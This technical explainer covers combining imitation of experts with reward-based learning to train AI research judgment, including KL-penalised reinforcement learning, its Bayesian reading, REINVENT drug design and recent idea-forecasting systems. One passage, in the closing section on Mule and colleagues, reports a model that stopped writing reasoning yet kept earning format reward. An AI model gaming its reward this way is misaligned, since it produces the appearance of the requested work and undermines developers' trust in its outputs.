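# Combining imitation of experts with learning from results in training research judgment

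## What expert choices and research results each teach

Research judgment, also called research taste, is the ability to predict which research directions, ideas or experiments will prove worthwhile. Scientists develop it over years, partly by watching what more experienced people choose to work on and partly by seeing how their own projects turn out. Machine-learning researchers are now trying to train AI models to do the same, and can use the same two sources. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two skills: judging which of several ideas has more potential for long-term impact, and proposing ideas that have it. A model can learn either skill by imitating experts, by receiving rewards based on how research turned out, or by imitating experts first and then using results to correct what it learned. Researchers who combine the two must decide how closely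 the model should stick to the experts' choices once it starts learning from results.

### One decision, two kinds of evidence

Suppose a battery laboratory can fund one project over the next two years. It could (A) refine the liquid electrolyte it already uses, (B) switch to a polymer, or (C) return to a ceramic that most laboratories abandoned a decade ago. The head of the laboratory asks twenty experienced colleagues which they would pick. Fourteen choose A, five choose B and one chooses C.

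She has those twenty answers within a week, and she could ask the same people about fifty other decisions next month. Results take much longer. The laboratory picks a direction, works on it for two years, and ends up with a cell that either survives the target number of charging cycles or doesn't. That is one data point, and it concerns only the direction the laboratory picked, so nobody finds out what the other two would have yielded. But if the ceramic works, the laboratory learns something that more polling would not have shown, since most people would have chosen A again.

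Expert choices also provide information only about the directions on the list. A fourth direction that none of the twenty experts thought of gets no votes, whether it is hopeless or brilliant.

Go had an unusually rich supply of recorded expert choices. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the AlphaGo paper, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. Science has no comparable source, though it does have a long published record of what people decided to work on. Expert choices are also noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) picked the best of four short texts and agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. There is little reason to expect more agreement about research directions.

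The scarcity of results can also be reduced, but the added data have limitations. Tong and colleagues took 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv, matched them by field and date, and built 720,341 pairs in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. These pairs cover only projects that somebody chose to carry out and write up, so they partly reflect the experts' selection. A citation is also a researcher's decision, which is why Tong and colleagues describe citation counts as a community verdict. Citation counts can therefore correct one expert's mistake, but they are a weaker check on a mistake shared by a whole field.

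### Imitating the experts

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model picks each action available in a given state (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*). For a research model, the state is a description of the problem and each action is an idea or direction, so the policy in the battery example is three probabilities that sum to one.

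Imitation adjusts those numbers to raise the probability of what the experts chose. The usual criterion is maximum likelihood, which minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to each recorded choice. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over A, B and C scores 1.10 on the twenty answers. A policy of 70% for A, 25% for B and 5% for C scores 0.75, the lowest possible score, because it matches the proportions in which the colleagues answered. The policy that imitation produces, before any learning from results, is the expert prior.

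A neural network learns to imitate experts through small changes to its parameters, each making the expert's choice slightly more probable. AlphaGo's network, trained this way, predicted the human move in 57.0% of the positions held back for testing.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitation training can be described as learning from a reward that is positive when the model's output matches the expert's and zero otherwise. Because this reward depends only on the match, it stays the same if fourteen experts choose A and A then fails. Jiang and colleagues add that imitation depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and that a model can compound its own errors once it drifts into a situation the demonstrations don't cover.

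### Learning from results

To learn from results, a model needs an outcome reward, a score based on how the research turned out. When real outcomes are too slow or too few, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating or outcome and score new ideas during training. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, then trained a reward model to give the chosen text the highest score. Tong and colleagues trained theirs, Scientific Judge, to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and predict which has more citations. They then used it on ideas that nobody had carried out, comparing each idea in a batch with every other one and setting its reward to the share of comparisons it won.

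The most common way to use such rewards is the policy gradient. The policy draws an action, a reward comes back, and training moves the parameters so as to make that action more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward minus some baseline. The reason this works takes one line of algebra. The expected reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a), summing over actions a, where π(a) is the probability of an action and r(a) its reward. Since the gradient of π(a) equals π(a) times the gradient of ln π(a), the gradient of J is

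∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ln π(a),

which is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself. So the model can estimate it by trying things. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the full derivation for sequences of actions, and shows that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected gradient alone while cutting the noise.

AlphaGo used nearly the same update to learn from human moves and from game results. The imitation step follows the gradient of the log-probability of the human's move. The reinforcement step follows the gradient of the log-probability of the program's own move, multiplied by +1 if the program went on to win the game and −1 if it lost.

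Suppose the three battery directions have true chances of success, unknown to everyone, of 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. The expert prior then succeeds 24.5% of the time on average. If each direction has one adjustable score that sets its probability of being chosen, the policy gradient for that score is the probability times the gap between the direction's chance of success and the average. That comes to −0.032 for A, +0.014 for B and +0.018 for C. The ceramic (C) beats the average by more than six times as much as the polymer (B), but its score gets only a slightly larger push because the policy so rarely tries it. A laboratory that drew ten projects from this policy would have a 60% chance of never trying C.

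Go shows what learning from results can do when results are quick and easy to get. After self-play training, AlphaGo's reinforcement network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network it had started from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later trained a successor without any human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). It predicted human moves less accurately than a network trained on them, but played much better. Its first run generated 4.9 million games in about three days, and no laboratory finishes projects at close to that rate.

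In the first AlphaGo paper, however, the imitation network was better at suggesting moves for the full program to examine as it searched through possible continuations, even though the reinforcement network was the stronger player. Silver, Huang and colleagues write that this is "presumably" because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on wins concentrates on the single best one. Their explanation fits the mathematics, since expected reward gives no credit for keeping a good second option. For choosing what to investigate next, the range of expert opinion may be as useful as the most popular choice.

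### Group-relative training

Tong and colleagues train both their judge and their idea-proposer with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a version of the policy gradient that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, whereas older methods usually train an extra network to estimate it.

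The model produces a group of, say, eight proposals for one prompt, and each gets a reward. A proposal's advantage measures how well it did relative to the group, and is calculated by subtracting the group's mean reward from the proposal's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one proposal out of eight succeeds (reward 1, the rest 0), its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

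Training then raises the probability of proposals with positive advantage and lowers the rest, but discourages large changes in any one round. It compares each proposal's new probability with its probability under the policy that generated the group. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the intended direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. With a band of 20% either way, if a proposal started at 5%, raising its probability above 6% brings no further improvement until the model draws fresh samples. Changes can still add up over many rounds, because each round measures from the policy the last one produced.

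The formula that Tong and colleagues use also subtracts β times the KL divergence between the current policy and a fixed reference policy. This term limits the policy's total distance from the reference, but GRPO systems differ in whether they use it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes the term but allows β to be zero, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out of its objective. Lambert reports that many training setups for reasoning models have switched it off. The term's effect also depends on the reference, which is typically the initial base model or the model after supervised training, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). The reference carries a strong expert prior only if it was trained on researchers' choices. A penalty toward a general-purpose language model mostly preserves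 the way that model already writes.

### Measuring distance from the experts

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference π_ref it is

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) ).

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average of ln(policy probability / reference probability) over the options, weighted by the policy's probabilities. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

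If the expert prior over directions A, B and C is 70%, 25% and 5%, and the policy after some training is 50%, 25% and 25%, then A contributes 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.70) = −0.168 to the divergence, B contributes nothing, and C contributes 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) = 0.402. The total is 0.234 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.155 nats, so the measure is not symmetric.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters a great deal when the expert prior gives an option little or no probability. Suppose the one colleague who favoured the ceramic, option C, had been away that week. The expert prior becomes 74%, 26% and zero. With the policy first, the term for C divides by zero, so the divergence is infinite for any policy that gives the ceramic any chance. With the expert prior first, the divergence for a policy of 50%, 25% and 25% is only 0.30 nats. Real neural networks almost never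 output an exact zero, so in practice the policy-first divergence is very large rather than infinite. If the prior gives C one chance in a million, the same policy has a divergence of about 2.9 nats, some twelve times the figure when one colleague out of twenty favoured C. A good option with very low or zero probability under the expert prior is called an expert blind spot.

The penalty in GRPO and most related methods is a divergence with the policy first, so it heavily penalises adding an option the experts ignored and lightly penalises dropping one they liked a little. For example, dropping the ceramic, which has a 5% prior, adds 0.05 nats to the penalty. Maximum-likelihood imitation minimises the divergence with the experts first, so it most heavily penalises failing to cover something an expert chose.

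### Three ways to combine them

Of the three hybrid schemes in common use, one penalises departure from a reference, called the anchor, during training. The coefficient β is the anchor strength.

| Scheme | Where the expert prior enters | Whether its pull lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (AlphaGo's policy network) | As the starting point for the second stage | Nothing in the objective pulls the policy back; the prior still shapes what the model tries early on |
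| Expert iteration (Anthony and colleagues) | In the first policy only, and only if that policy imitates people | Fades as each round supplies new choices to imitate |
| Standing KL penalty (Ziegler and colleagues) | As a fixed anchor inside the objective | Lasts as long as β stays above zero |

The name "expert iteration" is slightly misleading because the expert is a search procedure rather than a human. The search improves on the current policy, and the policy then learns to imitate the search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this as a cycle of mutual improvement. The loop can run without any human data, which is how Anthony and colleagues trained a program to play the board game Hex.

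Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for their standing penalty. It keeps some variety in the output, it stops the policy from leaving the range where the reward model is valid, and in some of their tasks it supplies part of the specification, since they asked people to rate style and relied on the anchor for coherence. The second reason applies most directly to research. A reward model that learned from published papers was trained on few ideas unlike those papers, so its scores for such ideas are guesses. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) develops a mathematical interpretation of the penalty as a form of Bayesian inference with the anchor as the prior.

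Starting a model at an expert prior and penalizing it for moving away from that prior have different effects over time. If two copies start at the prior and only one is penalized, they behave almost identically for the first few rounds. After thousands of informative results, the unpenalized copy settles wherever the rewards are highest, while the penalized copy stops somewhere short of that. But the starting point alone can also limit a model. If the prior gives the ceramic a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, even the unpenalized copy will in practice never try it, so it will never see it succeed or move toward it.

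The larger β is, the more evidence it takes to move away from the experts' choices. In the battery example, moving entirely to the ceramic raises the success rate from 24.5% to 60%, a gain of 0.355. If the prior gave the ceramic a 5% probability, this move diverges from the prior by 3.0 nats, which is multiplied by β to get the penalty. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.15, so the move is worthwhile. At β = 0.2 it is 0.60, so a complete move is not. If the prior probability was one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats, and even at β = 0.05 the penalty of 0.69 exceeds the gain.

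Those calculations assume that the 60% is real. A laboratory that tried the ceramic once and got lucky will see an even higher success rate, and a model with no anchor would reorganise the laboratory's whole programme around that result. An anchor limits such overreactions and keeps the laboratory from using scarce projects to rediscover what most experienced people already know doesn't work. But it also holds the model back from directions experts have overlooked, most strongly from those they have overlooked most thoroughly. A setting of β that protects against flukes therefore also slows the discovery of what the field has missed.

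## Why a penalty for leaving the expert prior works like Bayesian updating

The calculations so far compared two extremes, staying with the expert prior and moving entirely to the ceramic. Most policies lie in between, and for any given β one of them is best. The formula for that policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. We can also use the formula to calculate how good a neglected direction has to be to beat the one experts favour.

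### The best policy under the penalty

Write p(a) for the probability that the expert prior gives to option a, with π(a) and r(a) as before. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / p(a) ).

That is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the expert prior.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one option to another can't raise J, so the slope of J must be the same for every option. The slope for option a is

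r(a) − β ln( π(a) / p(a) ) − β.

Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives p(a) times exp(r(a)/β), times a number that doesn't depend on a. That number has to make the probabilities add up to one, so

π*(a) = p(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(a) exp( r(a)/β ).

The formula multiplies each option's probability under the expert prior by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is a tilted prior, which is the experts' distribution shifted toward options that scored well.

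Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. Putting π* into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging yields

J(π) = β [ ln Z − D(π ‖ π*) ].

The divergence is zero at π* and positive everywhere else, so π* is the only policy that maximizes J, and raising J moves the policy toward π*.

### Three directions worked through

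In another version of the example with three battery directions, experts overlook the ceramic (C) even more often. The expert prior is now 0.70 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.01 for C, and the rewards are scores of 0, 1 and 3, respectively, rather than chances of success.

At β = 1 the multiplying factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(3) = 20.09. Multiplying them by the prior gives 0.700, 0.788 and 0.201, which add up to 1.689. Dividing each by that total gives 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The same steps at other values of β give the rest of the table.

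| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | Divergence from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prior | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.21 |

At β = 1, the best policy has a J of 0.52, against 0.32 for staying with the expert prior. Choosing C every time would give a J of −1.61, because the reward is 3 and the penalty is 4.6 nats. Raising C from 1% to 12% incurs a much smaller penalty per unit of reward gained, which is why the best policy raises it only that far.

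C's share also responds unevenly to β. Lowering β from 2 to 1 roughly triples the share, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the share by five and makes it the largest.

### The match with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule starts from a prior probability for each hypothesis. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. It then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

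Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, matched each term to its counterpart in Bayes' rule. Their prior was a language model before fine-tuning. For a policy that has learned from researchers' choices, the prior is the expert prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, Z is the overall probability of the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

To define a likelihood, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means "this is optimal", and set the probability that O = 1 given option a to exp(r(a)). Probabilities can't exceed one, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves π* unchanged, so the rewards can be shifted to meet this requirement. Subtracting 3 from the rewards in the example gives −3, −2 and 0, with likelihoods of 0.050, 0.135 and 1. Multiplying these by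 the prior gives 0.035, 0.039 and 0.010, and rescaling them to sum to one returns 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. For other values of β, the likelihood is exp(r(a)/β).

The optimality variable comes from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing well as probabilistic inference, in which one assumes the behaviour was optimal and then infers what it must have been. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) trace it to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and Toussaint and Storkey in 2006, and to a 2018 tutorial by Levine.

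We can compute the posterior by hand for three options, but a model that writes research proposals has far too many possible proposals for anyone to add up Z. In such cases, statisticians often use variational inference, which adjusts a manageable distribution until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Korbak and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty performs variational inference.

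### How much evidence it takes to overturn the experts

The ratio of two options' probabilities under π* doesn't involve Z, which cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the ratio to work out when two options tie. For options x and y,

ln( π*(y) / π*(x) ) = ln( p(y) / p(x) ) + ( r(y) − r(x) ) / β.

So y overtakes x only when its reward advantage is larger than β times the logarithm of their prior ratio:

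r(y) − r(x) > β ln( p(x) / p(y) ).

In the battery example, B overtakes A once β falls below 1.13, since its reward advantage is 1 and ln(0.70/0.29) is 0.88. C overtakes A below 0.71 and overtakes B below 0.59. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the better one was about one-seventh as probable under the reference. Under the rule, the preference should switch at β ≈ 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

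In Bayesian terms, the rule determines how much evidence is needed to overturn an expert blind spot. The experts' odds for A over C are 70 to 1, so the results have to favour C by a factor of more than 70. At β = 1, that requires a reward advantage of more than 4.25, and C's advantage is only 3.

Because the prior ratio enters through its logarithm, deep blind spots are easier to correct than they look. If C's prior were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the advantage it needs over A would rise from 4.25β to about 13.5β, so a prior ten thousand times smaller would require only about three times as much evidence. This assumes that someone has measured C's reward.

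If the expert prior gives an option zero probability, the best policy does too, because zero times any factor is zero. Likewise, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the converse, that if the prior gives every option nonzero probability, the best policy does too.

If two directions are equally good, the reward term cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities under π* is the same as under the expert prior, whatever β is. A neglected idea exactly as good as the popular one therefore stays 70 times less likely. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds even for the ideal solution with unlimited data, so it isn't a failure of exploration.

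### Designing molecules with REINVENT

Drug designers were training models toward a tilted prior several years before Korbak and colleagues described the Bayesian interpretation. *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues, 2017) introduced REINVENT, a program that proposes new molecules. Its prior is a neural network trained on 1.5 million structures from the ChEMBL database, which are molecules that chemists had already chosen to study. The network writes SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. Of the strings it generated, 94% were valid molecules, and 90% of those were not in the training set.

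A second copy of the network, the agent, starts out identical and learns from a score S between −1 and 1. For each molecule the agent proposes, the program computes a target,

ln P_target = ln P_prior + σS,

and training reduces the squared gap between this target and the agent's own log-probability. Taking exponentials, the target is P_prior × exp(σS), the tilted prior before division by Z, with σ = 1/β. Leaving out Z does no harm. Averaged over molecules that the agent itself proposes, the gradient of the squared gap is exactly twice the gradient of the KL divergence between the agent and the tilted prior.

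The simplest test rewarded molecules without sulphur. About 66% of the prior's molecules qualified, and after training with σ = 2, 98% of the agent's did. The formula predicts about 99% for both sulphur-free molecules and valid strings, so training came close to the predicted optimum, although only 95% of the strings were valid. Ordinary policy-gradient training on the score alone also reached 98%, but by generating long carbon chains, with an average molecular weight of 585, against 371 for the prior and 367 for the agent. A third version added the prior's log-probability to the reward but left out the half of the KL penalty that rewards spreading probability over many molecules. It ended up generating small, simple molecules with an average weight of 232.

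Another test comes close to a controlled experiment on blind spots. Olivecrona and colleagues scored molecules by their similarity to Celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, and trained a new prior after deleting 1,804 structures resembling the drug from the training data. Celecoxib's log-probability fell from −12.7 to −19.2, making it about 700 times less likely under the new prior. The agent still found the drug, but took 400 training steps instead of 100.

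By step 1,000, Celecoxib made up about a third of the model's output. Another third was a close relative lacking one methyl group, with a log-probability of −15.2 and a similarity of 0.87. The overtaking rule explains the tie, because Celecoxib's score advantage is nearly equal to β times the log prior ratio. On the −1 to 1 scale, Celecoxib scores 1 and its relative 0.74, an advantage of 0.26. With σ = 15, β is 0.067, and β times the log prior ratio of 4.0 is 0.27.

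This blind spot was unusually easy to escape, because similarity gives partial credit for every step in the right direction and, with 128 molecules per step, the agent had about 51,000 scores to learn from by step 400. Research directions seldom offer partial credit or that many scores. In the test closest to drug discovery, the score was a statistical model's prediction that a molecule acts on a dopamine receptor. Molecules the model predicted to be active rose from 2% to 96% of the output, even with all known actives removed from the prior's training data. The agent also generated 7% of a held-out set of experimentally confirmed actives, but an agent whose prior was trained on the known actives generated 13%, so the blind spot still limited what the agent found.

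*Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) describes the open-source REINVENT4, which still starts from a network trained on ChEMBL data and adds a score to the prior's log-probability. The score is now usually a weighted combination of several desired properties, and the loss is a newer one called wDAP. *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (Thomas, Bou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to regularise such models.

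The value of σ changed most. Olivecrona and colleagues used values from 2 to 15 and reported that the method was robust to the choice. They also had many scores to learn from, 384,000 in one run according to *Faster and more diverse de novo molecular optimization with double-loop reinforcement learning* (2022). *Sample Efficiency Matters* (2022), a benchmark of how well such methods do with few evaluations, ranked REINVENT first, but only after raising σ to 500, and it calls the choice of σ vital.

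At σ = 500, an advantage of 0.01 in score outweighs a prior ratio of 148 to 1, so the prior has little influence. *Re-evaluating sample efficiency in de novo molecule generation* (2022) examined the molecules REINVENT generated under that setting on one task. In four runs out of five, the best molecules were far heavier and more fat-soluble than those in the training data. High scores there were weak evidence that a chemist would want the molecule.

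### Whether a reward is a log-likelihood

Korbak and colleagues define the likelihood as exp(r), which makes the reward r a log-likelihood by definition, but real rewards may not be log-likelihoods. They give the log-probability that a text is inoffensive as an example of a reward that is. The counterpart in research would be the log-probability that a project succeeds.

The choice of reward changes the best policy. In the earlier version of the battery example, directions A, B and C had prior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% and success chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. With the logarithms of those chances as rewards and β = 1, the best policy is 57% A, 31% B and 12% C. With the chances themselves as rewards, it is 67%, 26% and 7%. Only the first policy is the Bayesian posterior, even though both rewards rank the directions in the same order.

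Even the true posterior is an odd basis for choosing a project. It gives the probability that a successful project, drawn from what experts tend to try, went in each direction, and A is the most likely because experts try it so often. A laboratory that knew the success chances and cared only about success would pick C every time. Reasons to keep working on A, such as doubt about those chances or the value of variety, are not in the formula.

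The analogy is closest when each answer is simply right or wrong, as with mathematics problems that a program can check. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the tilted prior approaches the original prior conditioned on the answer being correct, which rules out wrong answers and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged.

Tong and colleagues reward their idea-proposer with the share of comparisons an idea wins against the others in its batch, so the same idea earns a higher reward when the others are weaker. Exponentiating this reward is a modelling choice, not a consequence of Bayes' rule.

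Bayes' rule also requires that the evidence be new, which is only partly true of citation-based rewards. Researchers' opinions shape both the expert prior and the citations, so multiplying the two can count the same consensus twice. A reward based on a measurement, such as how many cycles a battery cell survived, has much less of this problem.

### Whether β measures how reliable the evidence is

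The likelihoods of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. Halving β squares the factor exp(r/β), which has the same effect as seeing the same evidence a second time. In that sense, 1/β behaves like a count of independent results.

But β is the same for every option, and the objective doesn't adjust it as results come in. Suppose the laboratory tried the ceramic once and scored 3, or tried it fifty times and averaged 3. Both cases give a reward of 3 and therefore the same tilt, though a Bayesian would trust the fifty trials far more. To make the analogy hold, a developer would have to build the uncertainty into the reward, for instance by pulling scores based on few trials toward the average before training on them.

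Dymetman goes further and argues that β has "no transparent meaning", because its effect depends on how good the prior already is. For right-or-wrong rewards, he calculates that making 90% of answers correct takes a β of 0.23 if the prior is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the prior is already right 90% of the time, β is infinite because no tilt is needed. He suggests choosing the target success rate and deriving β from it, which requires an estimate of the prior's own success rate. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian view offers limited guidance for choosing such settings, and most developers set β by experiment.

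### Whether training reaches the best policy

Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best output, even if the reward is perfect and exploration is complete. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as merely opposing this pressure, and therefore needing careful tuning to prevent collapse.

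With the penalty, the best policy keeps some probability on every option, but in practice it may choose the same one almost every time. A β of 0.001 is common in language-model training, according to GX-Chen and colleagues. If two answers have equal priors and rewards 0.1 apart, the best policy at that setting makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times likelier than the other. A policy that collapses to one answer in such a case has reached the optimum its developers specified.

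GX-Chen and colleagues repair this by using the overtaking rule in reverse. Their method finds the outputs whose reward passes a threshold and picks the one with the highest prior. It then sets the reward of each other passing output to the picked output's reward plus β times the log of the ratio of the picked output's prior to its own. This makes all the passing outputs equally likely under the best policy. In the three-direction example at β = 1, with a threshold of 1, C's reward goes from 3 to 4.37 and the best policy's probabilities become 0.31, 0.35 and 0.35. The method discards the information that C scored higher than B, and it can raise the rewards only of options the policy has already sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues report that it improves quality and diversity in both language models and chemical models.

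Collapse can also happen because a network can't represent the tilted prior. Dymetman built a toy case with 27 possible three-character strings, of which 9 were correct, and a model too simple to connect the last character with the first. At β = 0.1 the model put 97% of its probability on one correct string, although a policy it could represent would have come much closer to the ideal distribution. He argues that a model that writes one token at a time can memorise one good answer much more easily than it can cover all the good answers in the right proportions. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

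Evidence from full-size language models is consistent with this. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning concentrates a model on some high-probability regions of its target at the expense of others. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the KL divergence in both directions during training. Raising β sharply reduced KL(policy‖reference), which the penalty controls. KL(reference‖policy), which grows when the policy drops things the reference would do, fell much more slowly. A strong penalty can therefore keep a model within what experts would do while it loses much of their range.

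Hwang and colleagues sample directly from the tilted prior, or posterior, instead of training the model to match it. Their method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small trained model to estimate the reward each attempt will end up with, and periodically drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. If these estimates were exact, the results would approach the posterior as the number of attempts grew. On three benchmarks covering online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, the method beat prompting, and with enough attempts it also beat GRPO. This approach moves computation from training to use, since every new question needs its own batch of attempts.

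## Models trained to judge and propose research ideas

Since 2025, researchers have published at least five systems that train language models to judge or propose research ideas. In one, the model first imitates published ideas, then learns through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Each of the other four omits, or barely uses, the imitation, the penalty or the reinforcement learning. None of the teams set out to measure how closely a model should stick to an expert prior, but their runs suggest that imitation added less than one might expect.

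### What the labels record

Two of the systems learn from experimental results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) pairs methods compared in the same conference paper and labels each pair with the method that won on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score). *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) takes its pairs from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that listed published scores on each benchmark. Experts still influence the labels indirectly, because researchers choose which methods to run and publish, and authors usually have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals.

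Tong and colleagues record which of two papers researchers cited more. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) sorts about 100,000 computer science papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to forty or more. Citations partly measure outcomes and partly reflect opinion.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on opinion alone, with a separate model for each of five raters. The raters, two PhD researchers and three language models, all scored the same 2,000 machine-written ideas, none of which anyone had tried.

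The teams also differ in the policy they start from and in how strongly, if at all, they keep the policy close to that starting point during training. Most build on Qwen, a family of openly available language models from Alibaba.

| System | What the labels record | Starting policy | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Outcome: benchmark wins | GPT-4.1 | No reinforcement learning |
| Mule and colleagues | Outcome: leaderboard scores | Qwen3-8B, in some runs after imitating explanations from papers | 0.00001, and 0.0001 in one attempted fix |
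| Tong and colleagues | Mixture: which paper has more citations | Standard Qwen and Llama models, with no imitation of researchers | 0.03 for the judge, 0.001 for the idea-proposer |
| Kale and colleagues | Mixture: citations per year | Qwen3-8B after imitating published ideas | 0.01 |
| Gu and colleagues | Opinion: one rater's scores | Qwen3-8B, with no imitation of researchers | 0 |

### Predicting which of two methods will win

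Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen, Mule, Tong and their colleagues ask each question twice with the order swapped, and count an answer only if the model picks the right idea both times. A model that always picks the first option scores zero, one that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that guesses at random but picks the same idea in both orders scores 50%. A rise from 20% to 50% may therefore mean only that a model has learned to ignore the order.

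Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 labelled pairs of methods from past papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method appeared after June 1, 2024, when the model's training data ended. With a separate program finding and summarising related papers for it, GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% before fine-tuning and 77.0% afterwards. They also trained it to explain its reasoning before answering, using its own explanations that had led to correct answers, and this version scored 48.0%. They suspect that a model performing near chance writes few sound explanations to learn from.

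They then gave 45 pairs from natural-language processing to 25 researchers in that field, with five judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the fine-tuned system on 29. Choosing the best expert for each topic after the fact raises the human score to 27. A margin of two to seven pairs is weak evidence that the model beats experts. The experts' own score, which is no better than chance, is more informative. On average an expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins. An expert prior built from these votes would contain little information about which method wins. However, picking the winner of a benchmark comparison is a narrower skill than choosing what to work on, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair.

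Mule and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from a much smaller model. Training Qwen3-8B on 10,619 pairs raised its score on 869 others from 20.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 reached 61.1% without such training. The training was supervised, but the model learned to reproduce the measured winner of each pair, not an expert's choice. It scored 70.9% on pairs about one standard deviation apart and 85.6% on pairs about two apart.

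On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the score fell to 45.7%. The change of field must explain part of that drop. Memory may explain another part, because the main test includes older methods whose success Qwen3-8B may have learned about before the training began, while the pairs from other fields come from papers published in 2024 or later.

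### What imitation added to the forecasts

A verdict without reasons is hard to check, so Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to give its reasons before its answer. They first tried reinforcement learning alone, with three points for a correct choice and minus three for a wrong one. The model could also gain or lose up to one point for format, for instance by marking off a section for its reasoning. Partway through training, it stopped writing any reasoning but still earned the format points. Mule and colleagues then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and raised β from 0.00001 to 0.0001. After that, the model repeated three or four sentences before each answer.

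Even with the higher β, a response that diverged from the anchor by 1,000 nats was penalized by only 0.1, while a right answer earned six points more than a wrong one. So the failure is weak evidence of what a strong anchor would have done.

A small amount of imitation did solve the problem. Mule and colleagues searched papers for passages explaining why one method had beaten another, and found them for 170 training pairs. A model that first imitated these passages kept writing coherent explanations throughout the reinforcement learning that followed, but it did not predict better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. It scored 37.5% after imitation and 71.4% after reinforcement learning, compared with 72.7% for reinforcement learning alone, a difference of 12 pairs out of 869.

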